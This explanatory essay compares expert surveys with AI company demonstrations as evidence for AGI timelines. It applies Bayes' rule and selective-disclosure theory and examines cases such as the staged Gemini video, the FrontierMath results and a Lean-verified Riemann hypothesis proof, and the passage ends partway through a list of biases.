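# Weighing AI company demonstrations against expert surveys when forecasting AGI

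## What is being forecast, and why the two sources disagree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around guesses about when it will arrive. Those guesses rest mostly on two kinds of evidence: demonstrations by the leading AI companies of what their systems can do, and surveys of experts.

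The two sources currently give very different years. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, announced that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside assessment of progress inside one company, Anthropic, as the biggest single reason.

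The gap looks like 23 years. Some of it disappears on inspection, because the two groups were forecasting different things.

### The milestones

In AGI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year a named milestone will arrive. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived.

LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely that is, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it does. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.8, as if one person had given all the numbers, yields 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median therefore falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

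AGI in that question means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work. The definition covers accountancy but not plumbing.

A superhuman AI researcher is narrower, since it could still be poor at law or medicine. Lifland and colleagues describe this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places it after the "automated coder", which replaces an AI project's entire coding staff, and before Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human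 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes last. The AI Futures Project used AGI to mean TED-AI when it charted its past AGI forecasts in August 2026.

Two more milestones come from surveys of published AI researchers that the organisation AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, with no human help, could do any task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. The milestone called full automation of labor applies the same test to every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The respondents' forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor, although the two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. The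 newest round, with answers from December 2024, moved the dates to 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu.

| Milestone | What the AI must outperform | Physical tasks count? | Limit on cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researchers, at AI research | No | None stated | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown: Lifland and colleagues |
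| AGI as LEAP defines it | A 90th-percentile professional, in every non-physical occupation | No | Five times the human cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100: Forecasting Research Institute |
| TED-AI | Top experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None stated | 35–65% before 2028: Lifland and colleagues |
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Yes | Cheaper than humans | 50% by 2042: Portfolio.hu |
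| Full automation of labor | Human workers, in every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than humans | 50% by 2098: Portfolio.hu |

The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding, but only parts of that order are firm. An AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive work can presumably do AI research too, so TED-AI should not come before a superhuman AI researcher. HLMI is more demanding than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to work more cheaply than people.

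Other pairs could arrive in either order. A superhuman AI researcher has to meet the highest standard in one job, while LEAP's AGI has to meet a lower standard in every office job and stay under a price cap, so a company could build either without the other. A TED-AI that was too expensive to run, or that its maker kept for internal use, would not count as AGI for LEAP. The AI Futures Project expects the superhuman researcher to come first because a company that has one can use it to build the rest.

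Some well-known forecasts don't fit anywhere in the table. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in February 2026 gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the site's definition requires general robotic abilities but not the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a loose definition, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said such a system already exists.

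Definitions do not explain the whole disagreement, though. The fairest comparison is between LEAP's AGI and TED-AI, since both cover office work in general. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's extra conditions (on sale, affordable, recognised by most of the panel) could explain a gap of some years between the two events. Reconciling the forecasts would require a gap of well over a decade, which seems unlikely for software.

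### Built, in use, and felt across society

Forecasters also predict dates for different stages of a technology's development and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Finally, it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

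Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

The time between stages is also disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories electrified, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own roll-out. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did in factories can accept a very early date for AGI and still expect the 2030s to look fairly ordinary.

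The 2027 forecast concerns only the first stage. A superhuman AI researcher could work inside a single company for months before any customer saw it. LEAP's definition falls between existence and wide use, because the system must be on sale but need not have many buyers. As worded, HLMI and full automation of labor are also first-stage milestones, although this is easy to forget. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read full automation of labor as requiring adoption, despite the instruction, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment.

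Other forecasters have different moments in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several that people conflate under the word "timelines", including the point when AI has taken over AI research and the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Forecasts can also differ in what they assume about politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A panelist who expects governments to step in could agree with the group on every technical point and still name a later year.

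### What each source has to go on

A demonstration is a result that an AI company produces with its own system and chooses to make public. An expert survey is a set of forecasting questions for people with known expertise in AI. A demonstration is evidence about the present, so forecasters have to add a model or a hunch to turn it into a year. A survey gives a year directly, but often without the reasoning behind it.

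Each camp has reasons to distrust the other's evidence. The AI Futures Project said in 2025 that it makes its own forecasts because experts are far from a consensus and most do not seem to have thought much about the question. Grace and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. However, the people closest to the demonstrations have a financial stake in them. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but also have an incentive to hype their work and a record of excessive optimism.

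The two groups have also seen different evidence. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at six leading venues, where the frontier companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio.hu reports that researchers at those companies are therefore probably under-represented. Most people outside the companies know only the publicly released models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment of Anthropic, argues that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are added to the chart.

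The timing of the surveys adds to the disagreement. LEAP's survey closed on 11 May 2026, almost six months before the assessment of Anthropic appeared, and the answers in the newest AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old at publication.

Sharing the evidence would narrow the gap but not close it. Eli Lifland, lead author on the AI Futures Project's update, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after reading the assessment. Mowshowitz read the same document and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

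### A scale of company evidence

"Company evidence" covers anything from a promotional clip to months of access to internal records. The scale below ranks it from weakest to strongest, treating evidence as weaker the more the company controls what an outsider learns.

1. An edited video. The company picks the task, the attempt and the cut, and viewers have no way to count the failures.
2. A self-reported benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the number at least means something definite. The company still ran the test itself and decided which scores to publish.
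3. A test run by outsiders. Someone else now controls the conditions, though the test itself may be poor. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the best models score near the top and the test stops telling them apart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade over the messier work people do in their jobs.
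4. An artefact that anyone can check, such as a proof or a working program. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the hypothesis as perhaps the most famous unresolved problem in mathematics. Once a proof is public, other mathematicians can go through it line by line, or have a computer do so, and nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the result. The proof does not reveal how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.
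5. Internal data opened to an outside assessor. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they saw data on how the company trains its AI, interviewed the people who build it, and had test scores for every model it had made, including three unreleased ones stronger than anything the public had seen.

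Internal data belongs at the top because it can include failures, unreleased systems and the rate of change from month to month, which a company would otherwise leave out. It is also the hardest kind for outsiders to verify. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's public report, and each company still decides whether to grant such access. Unlike readers of a computer-checked proof, readers of the report have to trust someone's judgement, in this case METR's. One company's data also doesn't settle the matter for the industry. Later the same month, OpenAI published richer data of its own and, on a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

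For each kind of company evidence, a forecaster therefore has to decide whether it justifies an earlier date for AGI than they held before seeing it, and how much weight to give it relative to the median of an expert survey. Most survey respondents have seen only what the companies chose to release.

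## How much a demonstration should change a forecast, in theory

A demonstration is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if it was more likely to happen if AGI is close than if AGI is far away. Forecasters can calculate how much to change a forecast with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The simplest version of the rule uses odds, which compare two hypotheses. Someone who gives one hypothesis a 20% chance and another 40% holds them at odds of 1 to 2. When evidence arrives,

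new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by ten.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2045, and a 40% chance of arriving later. An AI company then announces that its system has completed a hard research project unaided. The forecaster thinks such a success had an 80% chance of happening by now if AGI is coming by 2030, because today's systems must then already be close. The forecaster puts that chance at 50% if AGI is coming between 2031 and 2045, and still at 30% if it is coming later, because a system can succeed at one project with a method that is useless for most other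 work.

| | AGI by 2030 | AGI 2031–2045 | AGI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast beforehand | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of the demonstration in that world | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Product of the two | 16% | 20% | 12% |
| Forecast if the demonstration appears | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Forecast if it does not | 8% | 38% | 54% |

The products add up to 48%, the overall chance of seeing the demonstration. Dividing each product by 48% gives the new forecast. The odds form gives the same answer. The early and late worlds started at odds of 1 to 2, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, gives new odds of 4 to 3. The middle world's probability hardly changes because the chance of seeing the demonstration in that world was 50%, close to the overall 48%.

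If the forecaster spreads the middle world's probability evenly over 2031–2045, the median moves roughly five years earlier, from 2042 to about the end of 2036.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the forecast. If they had been 8%, 5% and 3%, the demonstration would have been far more surprising, but the new forecast would be the same. A surprising result is weak evidence about timing if it would be equally surprising in every world. The likelihoods are also judgements, since nobody can count how often such results precede AGI. A forecaster who gave this success a 60% chance in the late world would raise the probability of the early world only to 27%.

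### A company that publishes only its best attempt

Suppose the company gave its system many projects and announced only the best result. The chance that it would have something to announce is then 95% in the early world, 90% in the middle one and 85% in the late one. The likelihood ratio between the early and late worlds falls from 2.7 to 1.1, so the same announcement raises the probability of the early world from 20% to just 21% and moves the median by less than eight months.

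This is selective disclosure: publishing favourable results and withholding others. It requires no lying. Sarma and colleagues describe a milder, related case, in which Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard. A few hidden attempts are enough to remove most of an announced success's value as evidence. The table below assumes that each project succeeds independently with the original chances of 80%, 50% and 30%, and that the company announces a success if at least one project succeeds.

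| Attempts made | Chance of at least one success (early / middle / late world) | AGI by 2030, after one announced success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 50% / 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 96% / 75% / 51% | 28% |
| 5 | nearly 100% / 97% / 83% | 22% |
| 10 | nearly 100% / nearly 100% / 97% | 20% |

Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a company made. A forecaster who thinks one attempt and five attempts equally likely should move to 26%. This is closer to the answer for five attempts than for one, because the success makes it more likely that the company tried several times.

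Selection weakens the evidence from a result much less when that result would be very unlikely in the late world. For example, a feat might have a 30% chance of success in the early world, 5% in the middle world and 0.1% in the late world. If the company tried once and succeeded, the probability of the early world rises to 75%. If it secretly tried five such feats and announced one success, that probability still rises to 64%.

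*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. A sender who can omit data does best by overstating the case and publishing a selection of data that resembles what readers would expect if the overstated claim were true. Readers learn less when they can't tell how much data the sender had, but this loss is smaller when the most informative outcomes clearly separate one possibility from another.

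### What silence reveals

In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven they would have earned more by promising seven. A seller who promises nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with what the seller says, so the seller might as well tell them everything.

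Economists call this unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses to stand out. The seller with the next best product then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can take in only a few of them, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Someone reading a launch announcement with five benchmark scores could likewise assume that an unreported sixth score is no better than the weakest of the five.

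If AI companies met the conditions, forecasters could treat silence as failure. In the example of a company that publishes only its best attempt, hearing nothing lowers the probability of the early world from 20% to 9%. Forecasters can learn a lot from such a company's silence, even though its successes should barely change their forecasts.

The conditions are demanding, however. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that quality has a single dimension, that disclosure is free, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. AI companies and their audiences fail to meet several of them.

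The most serious problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding anything, because they don't know how many tests it ran. Milgrom's buyer, by contrast, can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, publishing only the results that help. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many uninformative experiments and publishing them all. If the audience is sufficiently unsure of that number, the sender can lose credibility.

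That loss depends on whether the sender could have gained from hidden tests. In Dai and colleagues' example, the audience acts cautiously when it thinks the good state has a 50% chance and boldly once it thinks the chance is above two thirds. A public result that leaves the audience at 50% is suspect, because the sender had reason to look for a better result in private and would have kept quiet about a bad one. A result that brings the audience to 75% is not suspect in this way, because the audience already acts boldly and the sender had nothing more to gain.

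Companies may also keep quiet about good news, as well as bad, because publishing a result can teach their rivals something. The unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic are an example. Dranove and Jin describe another reason for good sellers to keep quiet, which is that publishing a high score today may oblige them to publish a lower one later. If companies in the original example kept half their successes secret at random, silence would lower the probability of the early world only from 20% to 16%. A published success would still raise it to 33%, because random secrecy reduces the chance of a published success by the same proportion in every world.

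Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this on 324 people in a laboratory. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The other guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more for a high guess. In theory, everyone with a 2 or above should reveal it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did so, but most of those with a 2 hid it. They earned more by hiding it, because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

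Over 45 rounds, players came to behave as the theory predicts only in the version of the game where they learned the true number after each round. AGI forecasters get no comparable feedback about what companies have held back. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) applies the same theory to AI products and notes that suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

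### Why expected updates cancel out

In the first example, the demonstration had a 48% chance of appearing and would raise the early world to 33%. It had a 52% chance of not appearing, which would lower the early world to about 8%. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

0.48 × 33.3% + 0.52 × 7.7% = 16% + 4% = 20%,

which is the forecast before anything happened. The same is true of any evidence. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a short proof in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be "AGI arrives by 2030" and E be "the demonstration appears". H must come true either with E or without it, so

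P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's forecast, and the right side is the average of the two possible later forecasts. A forecaster who expects next year's models to shorten their timeline on average should therefore shorten it now.

The formula also limits how much an expected result can change a forecast. Since the last term cannot be negative, P(H | E) can never exceed P(H) divided by P(E). If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and is 90% sure of seeing the demonstration, seeing it can raise the forecast to 22% at most. Not seeing it could change the forecast much more. The limit applies only to the event the forecaster expected, including its timing. Someone who was sure an AI would finish such a project by 2035 would learn something if one did it in 2026.

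Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their trials. The courts took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and also a good one, because witches were supposed to pretend to be virtuous. Forecasters on both sides can likewise treat every outcome as support for what they already believe. An enthusiast may take a demonstration as proof that AGI is near and a quiet year as proof of secret progress. A sceptic may decide that any task an AI completes was easy, and that any task it fails shows how far off AGI is.

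The reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic is a test of the rule. Mowshowitz complains that many forecasters who changed their timelines should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace, and asks what they had expected METR to report. The report should have changed little for anyone who had believed the companies. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had expected progress to slow if anything, and had given the acceleration that followed only about a 4% chance. A large revision is reasonable after a surprise like that, provided the acceleration was much more likely if AGI is close than if it isn't. Mowshowitz's complaint is about the earlier expectations, since 4% was too low if the companies' statements were already good evidence.

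### The "no fire alarm" argument

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a demonstration should change their forecasts, but they may still disagree. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, argues that no demonstration short of AGI itself will produce agreement that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky's essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate in company mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no equivalent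 alarm before AGI, though there may be arguable signs, comparable to the smoke.

According to Yudkowsky, "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to a researcher whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped achieve it two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so the average researcher's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to it.

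Successes are ambiguous too. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky says, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without methods that generalise. The first impressive tasks that AI completes tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. This is also a selection effect, and it operates even when a company publishes everything, so forecasters are likely to underestimate the chance of seeing a demonstration in a world where AGI arrives late.

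The other part is whether people feel they have permission to react. Yudkowsky suggests that people who feel too unsure about AGI to act imagine holding the same probabilities in a world where everyone else shares them and agrees on what to do. If that feels very different, their hesitation doesn't come from the probabilities.

In the three-world example, one forecaster may think an announcement had an 80% chance in the early world and 30% in the late one, while another suspects hidden attempts and says 95% and 85%. They end up giving the early world probabilities of 33% and 21%, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. A sign can still be useful when forecasters disagree about it. Yudkowsky, for example, changed his views significantly after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, because its methods looked fairly general.

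The historical cases are weaker support. People remember Wright's and Fermi's forecasts because they were wrong, so these examples are selected too. Yudkowsky admits that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. A reader replied below the essay that being surprised shortly before an event doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster reasoned badly. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

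If experts would say "fifty years" no matter how far away AGI was, the likelihood ratio of their saying so is 1, and surveys of them contain no information about timing. Two anecdotes are far too little evidence for a claim that strong. The argument also applies less to evidence from inside the leading companies. Yudkowsky notes that Fermi no longer doubted the chain reaction three months before it happened, because by then he had seen all the relevant work. An assessor with access to a leading company's records is closer to Fermi's position than most survey respondents are.

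Other replies to the essay address the social part. One reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone might work as an alarm if people had practised acting on it. Others proposed asking researchers to name their own alarm in advance and say how much warning it would give. Yudkowsky had tried something similar at a conference, where he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, and they did so tentatively.

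Deciding in advance which result would count as an alarm also helps forecasters use evidence better. If they write down the likelihoods before the result is known, they cannot quietly adjust them afterwards. They can also check that the two possible new forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, average out to the current one.

So far the prediction of no agreement has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on the essay, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, which many people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems reached these milestones without general agreement that AGI was close. Even people who read the METR report closely did not come to agree. The social barrier seems lower than in 2017, since well-known forecasters now publicly name 2027. But if Yudkowsky is right that agreement will be missing whether AGI is two years away or thirty,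 the lack of agreement today is not evidence that AGI is far away.

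## Demonstrations that companies run themselves

How much a demonstration should change a forecast depends on how the company produced it, which companies rarely disclose in full. Seven well-known cases since 2023 show what they can leave out. Outsiders found serious faults in the company's claims in four cases and confirmed the claims in the other three.

### Claims that misled

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video of an interaction that did not happen live. In the video, a person draws a duck, plays hand games and hides a ball under cups while a voice comments on each move. Android Authority reported that, according to a Google spokesperson, the company had filmed the hands first and then prompted Gemini "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". According to Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, the researchers picked the best exchanges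 and edited them together.

*Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quotes Hsiao calling the Gemini video "completely real", apart from some shortening. The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach to demonstrating Gemini's multimodal capabilities* (2023) concludes that Gemini had the underlying image skills but could not hold the live conversation that made the video impressive.

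A year later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the problems and their solutions. Only a verbal agreement with the research group that made it, Epoch AI, kept OpenAI from training on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of the arrangement after the announcement. Epoch AI later tested the version of o3 released in April 2025, which scored about 10%. The lower score does not prove cheating, because the released model differed from the December one, which OpenAI had given far more computing time.

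The same month, Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The entry was a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version people could download came 32nd when LM Arena tested it. Meta had called the entry "experimental" in its announcement, but the site's operators said Meta should have made the tuning clearer.

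In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He was relying on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in already published papers, and Weil deleted the post. The mistake was easy to make. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the site moved 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of which mathematicians had solved years before. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different skill from solving an unsolved problem, which Weil had claimed GPT-5 could do.

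Later systems soon matched three of these four claims. Within about 18 months, people could talk to Gemini about live video from their phones. The best FrontierMath score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

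A forecaster who believed the companies would therefore have been wrong by about a year, which is small compared with the gap between 2027 and 2050. But these three cases come from a period of very fast progress. If progress had been slower, the same exaggerations could have misled people for much longer.

### Claims that held

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest, school students get six problems and two sessions of four and a half hours to solve them. Live Science reports that Google's 2024 entry needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and then ran for days. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for an unreleased model, whose answers three former medallists graded.

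Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the skill carried over to research, which had been reasonable to doubt because the contest problems were puzzles with known answers. After the contest, mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them and found that the models could help prove new results.

The second case comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces that work to its square root. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding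 the attack. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a flaw in the attack, withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

The third is Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who found the proof with Claude, posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later.

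### What a machine-checked proof rules out

A Lean file contains every definition and every step of a proof. A small program, the kernel, accepts the file only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This catches wrong steps that look convincing, which are the usual reason long human proofs fail.

In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the software company noze lists three remaining gaps. An author may assume something as an axiom instead of proving it. An author may also leave a placeholder for a missing step, or use a shortcut that hands some of the checking to other software. Finally, the theorem in the file may not be the famous one, because a person has to judge whether the Lean version matches the original problem.

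For the Riemann proof, outsiders closed these gaps within days. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This also rules out placeholders, which Lean records as extra axioms. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mint, the communities also ran several separate checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

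So the theorem is true, and nobody could have staged it the way Google staged its video. Anyone who checks a proof gets the same result no matter who wrote it, so the check can't show who wrote it or how.

Outsiders depend on Alpöge's account for that, and some of it was unreliable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* repeated his description of a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the figure was a joke and he later apologised for it. The 17 million lines were not a good measure of difficulty either, since Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof soon shrank to 76,000 lines.

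Lean gives no information about failed attempts, but Anthropic disclosed one in August 2026. It reported that it had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but produced a new, weaker result. This failure and the November proof together are more informative than the proof alone, because they suggest that the ability was new.

OpenAI has given a rough failure rate for a much larger set of problems. On 6 October 2026 it announced that an internal model had solved 372 long-standing problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9%. That is high for problems that specialists had failed to solve, especially since the model mostly worked from a single prompt, as *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. But OpenAI did not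 say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't determine the limits of its ability.

Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with Lean code. The critical blog post *Slopocalypse* reports that some of the proofs were wrong, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

It is harder to establish how much a human guided the work. Alpöge says that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude went far ahead of him. Hindustan Times explains that the argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a chain of transformations to replace it and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits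 that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times article that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. According to *Claude face à Riemann*, on the French site menow.fr, Alpöge published no repeatable procedure, so the proof does not show that the public version of Claude could solve the problem if someone simply asked.

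How much the human share matters depends on the milestone. A superhuman AI researcher has to choose its own direction, so a proof that needed an expert's steering is weaker evidence that one is near. The human share matters less when forecasting how quickly AI will speed up research, because a company can get the same speed from a team of people and AI. OpenAI's October results also show that models can often succeed without human guidance, but not yet that they could have done so in this case.

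### Six biases in demonstrations

The following biases are common, and even a correct proof can suffer from most of them.

1. Choice of task. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The disproof was a single formula. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said he would expect AI to be good at exactly this kind of problem, because people struggle to search through so many formulas and machines don't, as The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports. A company that picks problems of this shape will look more capable than its model is.

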